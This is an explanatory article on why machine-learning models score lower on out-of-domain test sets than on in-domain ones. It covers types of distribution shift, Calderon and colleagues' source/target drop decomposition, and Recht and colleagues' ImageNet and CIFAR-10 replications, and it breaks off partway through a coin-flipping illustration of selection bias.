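# Performance drops between in-domain and out-of-domain test sets: how they arise and how to find their causes

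## What a drop between two test sets is

A machine-learning model's published score usually comes from testing it on examples from the same source as its training data. The model tends to score lower on examples of the same task from another source, and this difference is the drop. It can range from a point or two to more than thirty points. The drop matters because people rarely use a model on exactly the kind of data its developers had. Its size alone is not enough to identify its cause.

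A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. In a typical case, with invented figures, a team collects news articles about companies, pays readers to mark each one as favourable or unfavourable, and trains a classifier on most of them. The classifier is right on 92% of the articles held back from training. On posts from an investors' forum, which other readers have marked in the same way, it is right on 78%, a drop of 14 percentage points.

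The team does not use all its articles for one purpose. It splits them at random into three parts. On the training set, a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its answers, until those answers mostly match the readers' labels. The algorithm leaves some settings open, such as the size of the model or the number of passes through the data, and for these the team turns to the development set (also called the validation set). It trains several versions with different settings, scores each on the development set and keeps the best. This is what tuning means. The winner's development score is slightly flattering, because the team picked that version partly for happening to suit those articles. So the team reports a score on the test set, which neither training nor tuning has touched. (Choosing between models by their test score inflates that score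 too, a problem known as test-set tuning.)

Duke University's course slides *Validation and Testing* say that this procedure assumes all three parts are independent draws from one distribution. In language work, the parts have usually come from one source, such as the Wall Street Journal in an example from Hockenmaier's lecture slides at the University of Illinois. The 92% therefore estimates how well the classifier would do on more news of the same kind. The classifier was also tuned on news, and the number of passes that works best for articles may be too many for forum posts.

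### A difference between two averages

A joint distribution p(x, y) gives a probability to every pair of an input x, here a text, and a label y. It therefore describes both how often each text occurs and which labels go with it. A dataset is a finite sample from such a distribution. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, define a domain as a joint distribution of this kind and a domain shift as a change from one to another.

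The definition is exact, but nobody can write down the distribution of forum posts. In everyday use, "domain" means genre, topic, style or medium, which have unclear boundaries. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had annotators sort English text into 11 genres. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), reached 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on five-sentence passages. The annotators all labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it came from a work of fiction. It is safer to define domains by where the data came from and how it was collected. An in-domain test set consists of held-out examples from the same source as the training data, collected in the same way. An out-of-domain test set consists of examples of the same task from a different source, or collected differently.

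For a model f, the true accuracy under p is an average over everything the source could produce:

A(f, p) = the probability that f(x) = y, for a random pair (x, y) from p

With q for the second distribution, the true drop is A(f, p) − A(f, q). This can't be observed directly. The measured drop is the difference between the shares of correct answers on two finite test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, make the same distinction between the loss on a population and the loss on a test set. The measured drop can differ from the true one because of test-set tuning or sampling error, which is chance variation in which examples end up in the sample. Sampling error is easy to bound when the sample is large. ResNet-152, a standard image model of the time, scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet images and 67.0% on 10,000 new ones. With that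 many images, a 95% confidence interval (a range computed so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value) extends at most about one point either way, so most of the 11-point drop needs another explanation.

An average also doesn't show where the errors fall. With a forum score of 78%, the classifier could be somewhat worse on every sort of post, or it could equally still score 92% on four posts in five and only 22% on the rest, which might all be sarcastic. A property that can be named, such as sarcasm, is called a phenomenon, and the posts that share it form a slice of the test set.

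### Three ways the distribution can change

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given its label.

In an input shift, which most papers call covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. For example, forum posts contain slang and misspellings that newspapers avoid, but a given sentence should get the same label in either place. Recht and colleagues mention that phones and cars have changed a good deal since the late 2000s, when ImageNet's makers collected its images. A photograph of a newer phone is an unfamiliar input, but its label is the same. Accuracy can fall for two reasons. The model has learned only an approximation to p(y | x), which may be poor where training examples were scarce. The new inputs may also be more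 ambiguous, in which case even a perfect model would get more of them wrong.

In a shift of label frequencies, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. A sentiment classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad reviews may be used on reviews of a faulty product, where nine in ten are complaints, though each complaint reads much like those in the training data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a visual example, in which a pneumonia detector is trained on chest X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease, and in January it suddenly flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but it is more common. This also changes p(y | x), and with it the right answer for an ambiguous X-ray, even though the definition of pneumonia is the same. Suppose a certain shadow is 20 times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as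 in one without. If the true rate of pneumonia is 0.1%, a patient with the shadow has a 2% chance of having it; if the rate is 5%, the chance is 51%.

The third possibility is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Here p(y | x) differs between the datasets, typically because the meaning of an input or the rule for labelling it has changed. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. With images, one team may label a photograph of a dog in a car by its largest object and another by its most prominent animal.

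Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) complained in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* that researchers used different names for one concept and one name for different concepts. The terms are still inconsistent. Lipton and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in p(y), while Hupkes and colleagues use it for a change in p(y | x). It is therefore best to look for the formula rather than rely on the name.

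Real datasets also tend to differ in more than one factor at a time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set combined changes aside because they consider them rarer and too hard to solve. It seems doubtful that they are rarer between datasets from different sources. Hupkes and colleagues note that a change of textual domain often inadvertently changes the labelling too, and Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, cites criticism that the pure forms are not enough for common adaptation tasks.

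### The two tasks behind most of the evidence

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which was built from photo captions. Crowd workers saw a caption, such as one about two dogs running through a field, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (there are animals outdoors), one that might be true (puppies are chasing a stick) and one that was definitely false (the pets are on a couch). This procedure makes the three labels about equally frequent, and it yielded 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for development and test.

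The captions in SNLI describe visible scenes, so they rarely mention time, belief or obligation. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to cover such topics. It contains 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, collected with instructions much like SNLI's. Only five genres appear in the training data. ESIM, a strong neural network of the period, scored 72.3% on test pairs from those five genres and 72.1% on pairs from the other five, which the same people had collected in the same way.

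Accuracy fell far more when the dataset changed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on one corpus and tested them on others, including SICK, a smaller corpus of automatically constructed sentence pairs. The table gives the accuracies for ESIM and for BERT, a language model first trained on large amounts of general text.

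| Trained on | Tested on | ESIM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 59.2 | 75.5 |
| SNLI | SICK | 54.3 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 66.4 | 80.4 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9 | 55.0 |

ESIM and BERT are old models, but their results still show that how foreign a text looks to a human reader is a poor guide to the size of the drop. ESIM lost 10.4 points going from MultiNLI to SNLI, although SNLI's sentences are simpler and its label definitions are nearly the same. BERT lost 3.6 points in that direction and 14.9 in the other.

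The second task, image classification, assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, which has ten classes in the benchmark CIFAR-10 and a thousand in ImageNet. Recht and colleagues made new test sets for both by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, including the image source and the labelling instructions. Accuracy was still 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one. They had meant to build in-domain test sets but found the original distributions "astonishingly hard to replicate".

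### Cases that strain the definitions

Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences in which a boat sinks in the Pacific and a boat sinks in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, and neutral otherwise. Suppose two datasets contain the same pairs of this kind, but only one dataset's guideline tells annotators to assume a single event. The inputs are identical, but p(y | x) differs, and the label frequencies differ as a by-product. A model that has mastered the first guideline gets every such pair wrong under the second, and the better it learned, the larger its drop, which measures a disagreement between the guidelines. Hupkes and colleagues point out that when an example has contradictory labels in training and test data, it is unclear what good generalisation would be. Something similar happens in the table above, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis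 found that SICK has a narrower, more logical notion of contradiction than SNLI.

The kind of shift also depends on what counts as the input. "It doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara, so the relation between text and label changes across the two domains. If the input also includes the product category, "software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run" are different inputs with stable labels, and the change becomes an input shift.

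"The same inputs with another label balance" can describe two situations. If p(x) is identical in both datasets, p(y) can only differ because p(y | x) does, as in the boat example. More often, someone has removed many of the examples from one class. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs per label, and a model gets 95% of the contradictions, 90% of the entailments and 80% of the neutral pairs right, or 88.3% overall. If 900 contradictions are removed at random, the model's expected score falls to 85.5%, even though the test set has no new sentences or changed labels. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would reveal the cause, since the expected accuracy on each label stays the same.

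The term "in-domain" is ambiguous for pretrained models. Pretraining is a general first stage in which a language model mostly learns to predict words in huge collections of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task. In prompting, the user puts an instruction, and perhaps a few solved examples, into the input without changing the model's parameters. A test set can therefore match or differ from the pretraining text, the fine-tuning data or the examples in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues define in-domain by the fine-tuning data for fine-tuned models and by the examples in the prompt for prompted ones. They found performance drops in both, but the drops were smaller and less consistent for prompted models.

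When a model is given an instruction and no examples, the test set can only be compared with the pretraining data, which outsiders often cannot inspect. Hupkes and colleagues classify such experiments as "assumed shift". In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that read both images and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93.1% on images classed as in-distribution and 58.3% and 41.7% on two sets classed as out-of-distribution. OpenAI has not published the training images, so this classification cannot be based on a check against them. Conversely, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a toy model from scratch on children's stories without typing errors, so that a misspelt word is new to the model. For anything larger, a claim about a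 drop has to name the stage of training it is measured from.

### What could explain the 14 points

The team with the news classifier has several candidate explanations, and more than one may be true at once.

- The forum sample was unluckily hard or the news sample unluckily easy, and another draw would give a smaller gap.
- The 92% was too high to begin with, because the team or its predecessors chose models by their score on that same news test set.
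- Forum posts are harder for any classifier, including one trained on forum posts. The target drop, which compares the transferred classifier with exactly that one, takes this into account.
- The forum has a different mix of favourable and unfavourable posts, and the classifier was always weaker on one of the two.
- The forum's readers applied another standard, so that some of the "errors" would have counted as correct answers on the news set.
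- The classifier relied on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Perhaps unfavourable articles nearly always mentioned a lawsuit, and angry investors seldom do.
- The forum is full of particular phenomena, such as sarcasm or rhetorical questions, that the news articles hardly contained, and the classifier never learned to handle them.

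## Harder data or poorer transfer

The news classifier may have lost 14 points because forum posts are hard for any classifier, or because what it learned from news doesn't carry over to them. Labelling forum posts for training would help a lot if the problem is poor transfer, but not much if the posts are hard for any classifier. The source drop can be 14 points in either case, because it is the difference between scores on two test sets that may not be equally difficult.

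### Three scores and an identity

Calderon and colleagues separate the two explanations with one extra measurement. They use three scores. In each abbreviation, the first letter stands for the training data and the second for the test data:

- SS, the source in-domain score: train on the source, test on the source (92% for the news classifier).
- ST, the cross-domain score: train on the source, test on the target (78%).
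- TT, the target in-domain score: train the same kind of model on the target and test it there.

Three differences follow:

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

in-domain difference = SS − TT

Adding TT to the source drop and subtracting it again gives SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT), or in words:

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

Both scores in the target drop come from the same test set, so its difficulty affects both, and only the training data differs. The in-domain difference compares two models, each tested on the domain it was trained on. It doesn't include ST, so it can't reflect a failure of transfer.

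Calderon and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment. A model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, so the source drop is 15 points in both cases. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores 70 on C. For B, the source drop consists of a target drop of 5 and an in-domain difference of 10. For C, it consists of a target drop of −5 and an in-domain difference of 20. Training on B's data instead of A's would therefore raise the score on B by 5 points, but training on C's data would lower the score on C by 5.

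Each of the two drops can be positive or negative, which gives four scenarios. The table also includes two shifts in the opposite direction, starting from a model trained on C.

| Shift | SS | TT | ST | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Classic |
| A to C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 15 | −5 | 20 | Observed |
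| C to A | 70 | 90 | 85 | −15 | 5 | −20 | Unobserved |
| C to B | 70 | 80 | 85 | −15 | −5 | −10 | No Challenge |

The Unobserved scenario is easy to miss because the model's score rises by 15 points in the new domain. A model trained in that domain would still score five points higher.

A negative target drop means that training on another domain gave better results on the target domain than training on the target domain itself. This can happen by chance when the true difference is small. Calderon and colleagues illustrate another possible cause with an example from mathematics teaching. A model trained on elementary problems can solve the warm-up questions in a graduate-level set, but a model trained only on graduate problems may not learn even the basics because the problems are too hard.

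### What happened across 14,000 shifts

Many earlier benchmarks had only test data for their target domains, so nobody could compute TT on them. Calderon and colleagues assembled seven language tasks with five or six domains each, and gave every domain within a task the same amount of training data, so they could use each domain as both source and target. They fine-tuned 12 models and prompted nine larger ones, including GPT-4, with a few solved examples. For the prompted models, these examples take the place of training data in SS, ST and TT. Across all models and settings, the study covers more than 14,000 domain shifts.

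The table gives the average drop for each task and an R², the share of the variation in source drops explained by a linear relation with the in-domain difference. Drops for the first four tasks are in points of F1, which combines precision and recall. Drops for the other three, in which the model writes text, are in points of BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text.

| Task | Average drop, fine-tuned | R², fine-tuned | Average drop, prompted | R², prompted |
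|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 3.45 | 0.34 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 0.83 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 22.99 | 0.27 | 3.37 | 0.99 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Calderon and colleagues conclude from the high R² values that a large source drop often comes from a move to a harder domain. They don't count how many of the large drops had this cause, and R² doesn't measure that. Some correlation is also built in, because the in-domain difference is part of the source drop. If SS, TT and ST were unrelated and varied equally, the two differences would share only SS, giving a correlation of 0.5 and an R² of 0.25. For fine-tuned models, R² is barely above 0.25 on the two tasks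 with the largest average drops, sentiment analysis and aspect-based sentiment (finding each feature that a review mentions, such as a laptop's battery, and the opinion of it).

R² also reflects only how drops vary, not how large they are. Calderon and colleagues point out that a high value does not mean the target drop is near zero. A model with a target drop of exactly 20 points on every pair of domains would have an R² of 1. Difficulty also cancels out in the averages because every domain serves equally often as source and as target, so the average in-domain difference is zero and the average source drop equals the average target drop. The 23-point drop on aspect-based sentiment therefore comes from poor transfer. For most of the other tasks, difficulty explains well why some shifts cause larger drops than others, but it can't explain why shifts cause a drop on average.

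The scenarios show a similar pattern. If the domain of the training data made no difference, all six possible orderings of SS, TT and ST would be equally likely, and the Classic scenario, which covers two of them, would make up a third of the results. Among fine-tuned models it made up more than half in most tasks, while all four scenarios were common among prompted models.

The source drop and the target drop can differ widely. On aspect-based sentiment, GPT-3.5's largest source drop was 37.0 points, but its largest target drop for any pair of domains was 2.4, so at least 34.6 of the 37.0 points must be in-domain difference. On the same domains, the best fine-tuned model had almost the same largest source drop, 35.3 points, but its largest target drop was 32.4.

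GPT-3.5's small drop doesn't mean it is good at the task. It averaged 52.7 with examples from the right domain and 51.9 with examples from another, while the fine-tuned model went from 74.4 to 47.2. A handful of examples changes a prompted model's behaviour only a little, so swapping them has little effect on its score. The target drop of a prompted model measures the effect of that swap, not how much the model could gain from thousands of labelled target examples. The comparison also uses only three domains per task and 200 test examples from each, so differences of about a point are too small to rely on.

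Larger fine-tuned models scored higher both in-domain and across domains, and their drops tended to be smaller. The average drop fell from 2.63 points with RoBERTa-Base (125 million parameters) to 1.48 with RoBERTa-Large (355 million) on natural language inference, and from 3.46 to 2.97 on sentiment analysis. Prompted models showed a similar but less regular trend. More training data also raised both scores. It left the average drop about the same in classification but increased it in summarisation and title generation, perhaps because the model fitted its source domain more closely.

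The cross-domain score correlated much more strongly with the target's difficulty than with the model's in-domain score. For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation of ST with TT was between 0.68 and 0.95 in five of the seven tasks. Its correlation with SS was never above 0.31. So the news classifier's 92% is a poor guide to how it will do on a forum, and even a modest labelled sample from the forum is more useful.

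These drops are mostly small, partly because of the study's design. The domains within a task differ mainly in topic, and Calderon and colleagues deliberately avoided changes in annotation guidelines and kept label frequencies the same. When they let the share of unanswerable questions vary between 5% and 40% across domains, RoBERTa-Large's worst source drop in question answering rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points, although its average drop hardly changed. They did not test transfers such as SNLI to SICK, where the whole construction of the dataset changes, or challenge sets, which researchers build to be hard and which therefore tend to produce a large in-domain difference.

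### When the target score misleads

The target drop is only as reliable as TT, which requires labelled training data from the target, and often there isn't enough. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice, doesn't use a purely target-trained baseline for any of its datasets. Where feasible, it trains the comparison model on a mixture of source and target data, which needs fewer target labels and still keeps the test set fixed. For wildlife photographs and program code, it uses the ordinary source drop instead. It splits a large number of cameras and code repositories at random between training and test, so the two sides can be expected to be equally hard.

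The split depends on how much target data the team has. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the team trains a second classifier on 10,000 forum posts and it scores 84% on the forum. The 14-point drop then splits into a target drop of 6 points and an in-domain difference of 8. With only 500 posts to train on, the forum classifier might reach 76%, and the split becomes −2 and 16. The forum now looks much harder and transfer seems to cause no loss, though neither the news classifier nor the forum has changed. This is why Calderon and colleagues gave all the domains in a task training sets of equal size.

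A mixture can also contain too little target data to be informative. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) added 1,010 images from a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set to the original training set, retrained a network and tested it on the remaining 1,011 new images. The network scored 85.06% and 85.36% in two random splits, compared with 84.9% without the extra images. The researchers took this as further evidence against a large distribution shift. But the new images made up only about 2% of the training data, which included the 50,000 original images, and a test on 1,011 images has a margin of error of about two points. The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from target data.

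Errors in the target labels distort the split in another way. Suppose a fraction e of the forum's test labels are wrong at random. With two classes, a classifier whose true accuracy is a then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

Random label errors multiply any difference between two classifiers on this test set by 1 − 2e. If the true values are SS = 92, TT = 90 and ST = 80, the target drop is 10 and the in-domain difference is 2. With 10% of the forum's test labels wrong, TT becomes 82 and ST becomes 74. The target drop is now 8 and the in-domain difference is 10, so the errors make the forum data look harder than it is. Consistent errors look like poor transfer instead. If the forum's readers regularly misread sarcasm, a forum-trained classifier learns to repeat their mistake and scores higher for it, while a classifier trained elsewhere is marked wrong when it disagrees with them.

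### Human accuracy and the confusion score

TT measures how hard the data is for one kind of model with one amount of training. Human accuracy is an alternative that needs no target-trained model. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured it on the new ImageNet test set, whose images Recht and colleagues had described as slightly "harder". Five people studied ImageNet's thousand classes using only images from the original collection. They then labelled 1,000 original and 1,000 new images, shuffled together. About 18% of the original images had more than one acceptable label, so an answer counted as correct if it matched any label that expert reviewers had accepted for the image.

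The five people's accuracy differed between the two sets by −0.5 to 0.9 points, while the three models that Shankar and colleagues list beside them lost 5.3 to 8.4 points. All five people co-wrote the paper, and three had reviewed the test images' labels months earlier, but the other two had never seen the images and showed the same pattern. With 1,000 images per set, each person's gap is uncertain by about two points either way, which is too little to explain the difference between the people and the models.

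The new images are therefore no harder for trained people, and blur or ambiguity is unlikely to explain the models' losses. Scoring did account for part of the original drop, which was about 11 points when only one label counted as correct and 5 to 8 points under the more generous rule. However, we can't infer from human accuracy how well a network trained on the new kind of image would do, because people and networks find different things difficult. The people made most of their mistakes on fine distinctions between animals, especially dog breeds, while the models' accuracy was more even across classes. A test set that is equally hard for people can therefore still have a large in-domain difference for a network.

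Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measure difficulty from the models' side, without any labels for the new images. They train several networks on CIFAR-10 that differ only in their random starting point and the order of the training images. For a test image x, each network gives a probability for each of the ten classes. Averaging over the networks after training pass t gives the probabilities p₁, …, p₁₀, whose entropy is

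sₜ(x) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀)

The confusion score is the average of sₜ(x) over all training passes. The entropy is 0 if the networks are certain and agree, 0.69 if the averaged probability is split evenly between two classes, and 2.30 if it is spread evenly over all ten.

The mean confusion score was 0.357 on the original test set, where accuracy was 83%. On CIFAR-10.1, the new test set by Recht and colleagues, the score was 0.550 and accuracy was 71%. On CINIC-10, a larger and noisier collection with the same classes, the score was 0.640 and accuracy was 57%. Şimşek and colleagues grouped the images by score, measured accuracy in each group on the original test set, and weighted these accuracies by how common each group was in a new set. The weighted average closely predicted the accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. Much of the drop on CIFAR-10.1 therefore seems to come from a larger share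 of the kinds of images that were already confusing in the original test set.

This doesn't prove that the new data is simply harder, because the score comes from networks trained on the source. They can be uncertain about an image unlike anything in CIFAR-10 even if a network trained on similar images would classify it easily, so the score mixes the in-domain difference with the target drop. The score also misses errors that all the networks make with confidence. For example, they classify a plane photographed over the sea as a ship, and the image gets a low score. Many of the images labelled "truck" that they confidently classify as cars are mislabelled cars. The prediction was worst for CINIC-10, which has the most wrong labels.

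### A 73% loss, relative to what?

The reference point matters just as much with recent language models. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) report "large performance drops (73% average loss)" when users' prompts differ from those in a model's fine-tuning data. This figure could be misread as the models losing 73% of their score.

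The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between the public and OpenAI's models. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first English prompt and response of each conversation and divided them by period, by type of user (early or late adopters, heavy or light users) and by region. This gave 192 combinations of a training set and a differing test set. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. For each combination they also fine-tuned an "oracle", the same base model trained the same way on prompts from the test set's own period, user group or region. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

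The "loss" is the share of these head-to-head comparisons that the oracle won. The table shows how much it depends on the type of shift.

| Shift between | Source-trained model loses | Source-trained model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User groups | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Regions | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The study compares TT with ST. Seegmiller and Preum did not measure SS, the performance of the source-trained models on prompts from their own source, so the study can't show that any model got worse when its users changed. The comparison also counts only which answer was preferred, not how much better it was. If a judge rated the oracle's answers 8.1 out of 10 and the other model's 8.0 on nearly every prompt, the loss rate would be close to 100%, so a loss rate of 73% does not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong or even poor.

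The average also combines very different results for time and the other two shifts. Between periods, the share of comparisons that the source-trained model lost was only seven percentage points higher than the share it won. This is partly because the oracle for a given month trained on all the data up to that month, including the earlier months the source-trained model had trained on. However, the gap tended to widen as the training data got older.

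The results for user groups and regions are harder to dismiss. The source-trained model lost almost everywhere, even though each pair of regions appears in both directions. If Tokyo's training data were simply better than California's, that model would have won in one direction and lost in the other. This points to a real advantage for local training data, at least as judged by GPT-4o, but the size of the advantage is puzzling. MAUVE measures similarity between collections of text, with 1 being the most similar. Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike (0.61) than prompts from different periods (0.54), yet the loss rate was twice as high. Seegmiller and Preum report a similarity of 0.96 for randomly drawn sets of prompts, but they give no win and loss rates for two models trained on such sets. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much of the 87% comes from the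 change of users.

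## Tuning to the old test set or a changed distribution

The comparison with a target-trained model assumes that the news classifier would also score about 92% on fresh news articles. If tuning to the test set inflated that score, the classifier would score lower on them, and some of the 14-point drop would not be due to the switch to forum posts.

Recht and colleagues allow for this by splitting a drop into three terms. Write S for the old test set, a finite sample from the distribution p, and S′ for the new one, a sample from q. They use error rates; in accuracies, the split is

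A(f, S) − A(f, S′) = [A(f, S) − A(f, p)] + [A(f, p) − A(f, q)] + [A(f, q) − A(f, S′)]

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The drop from the old test score to the new one is the sum of three terms. The first, the adaptivity gap, is the amount by which the old test score exceeds the model's true accuracy on the old distribution. Tuning to the old test set makes this gap larger. If nobody used that test set to choose the model, the gap contains only sampling error. The second, the distribution gap, is the drop in true accuracy from the old distribution to the new one. The third is the sampling error in the new test set, which tuning can't affect because nobody chose the model by its score there.

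As an invented example, the news classifier's true accuracy might be 90% on news and 79% on the forum. The 14-point drop in its score, from 92% to 78%, would then consist of an adaptivity gap of 2 points, a distribution gap of 11 and a sampling error of 1. In practice the team sees only the two scores and can't tell from one model's drop how large each term is, so Recht and colleagues compared many models.

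### Copies of two benchmarks

CIFAR-10's creators chose its 60,000 images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures sorted by search keyword. Recht and colleagues traced each image back to its keyword and matched the keyword frequencies, because a class can contain many images of a specific kind. The most common keyword for "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". One team member acted as the original student labellers and selected about 9,000 candidates after looking at the existing images for each keyword. Another acted as the original researchers and removed unclear pictures. The team then sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images, replaced near-duplicates, and ran no classifier until the new set, CIFAR-10.1, was finished.

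For ImageNet, the team collected candidate images from a similar period on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the original makers had also used. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw grids of 48 images and clicked on those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of these workers who clicked on it, a rough measure of how readily people recognise the class. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the team could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each original class and draw ten new images per class to match it. The new set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images.

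The drops, 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet-V2, tended to be smaller for better models.

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
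| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Straight lines fit the results closely:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. A slope above 1 means that a one-point lead on the old test set becomes a lead of more than one point on the new one.

### The argument against tuning

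Recht and colleagues use these slopes to argue that tuning did not cause the drops. The argument has three premises:

- Later models have had more tuning on the test set than earlier ones, because researchers kept building on whatever had scored well there.
- If tuning caused the drops, the adaptivity gap would grow over time, and each point gained on the old test set would bring less than a point on the new one.
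- Each point gained on the old test set in fact brought more than a point on the new one.

Later models have plausibly had more tuning, but Recht and colleagues assume this rather than measure it. The lines they fit also relate accuracy on the new test set to accuracy on the old one, not to dates or numbers of tuning runs. Comparing the two benchmarks gives their argument some indirect support. Training on CIFAR-10 takes little compute, so researchers have probably tuned on it far more than on ImageNet, yet CIFAR-10 has the steeper slope.

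The claim that tuning would show up as diminishing gains is weaker. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might add about the same number of points to every model's drop, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. A shrinking distribution gap could also mask a growing adaptivity gap. Suppose an early model loses 12 points, all because the new images are harder. A later, better model loses only 7 points to harder images but another 3 to tuning. The drop has shrunk from 12 points to 10, so the slope is above 1, even though the loss from tuning has grown from 0 to 3 points.

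The distribution gap does tend to shrink in this way, since a model with 98% accuracy has few correct answers on difficult images left to lose. On CIFAR-10 the drop fell from 12.5 points for the weakest model in the table to 2.9 for the strongest. But the weakest model's error rate was 1.9 times as high on the new images as on the old, and the strongest model's was 2.8 times as high. The shrinking drop in points is therefore weaker evidence against tuning than it seems.

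Two follow-up experiments on CIFAR-10 test particular forms of the problem more directly. If researchers had fitted a network's settings to the old test images, other settings should do clearly better on the new ones. Recht and colleagues retrained a VGG network with many combinations of learning rate, dropout and weight decay, which all strongly affect accuracy. The best combination raised accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%, and even this gain is overstated because they chose the combination by its score on those images. They also found that about 800 of the 10,000 old test images were near-duplicates of training images, and that most classifiers labelled almost all of these correctly. Without them, a model with 93% accuracy would score 92.4%, so the near-duplicates account for 0.6 points of a drop of 8 or more.

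Recht and colleagues offer two possible reasons why years of tuning caused so little overfitting. Researchers mostly adopt a new model only when it improves on the previous best score, which limits how much they learn about individual test images. The models they try are also fairly similar, trained by much the same method on the same data, so few may suit the old test images but not others.

### How matching made the new images harder

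The distribution gap is therefore the most likely main cause of the drop, and a second experiment shows how sensitive this gap is to the choice of images. Recht and colleagues drew two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates but required higher selection frequencies.

| Choice of new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
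| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The team had checked the labels in all three sets, but accuracy differed by 14 points between them. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set should have been no harder than the original.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces the discrepancy to the matching itself and explains it with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and the coins in pile B are fair. To find coins in B that match those in A, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the ones from B that land heads each time. About one fair coin in 1,024 passes. Its record matches that of a coin from A, but it is still fair, so in ten more flips it will land heads five times on average. The first ten flips can't show this because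 they were used to select the coin.

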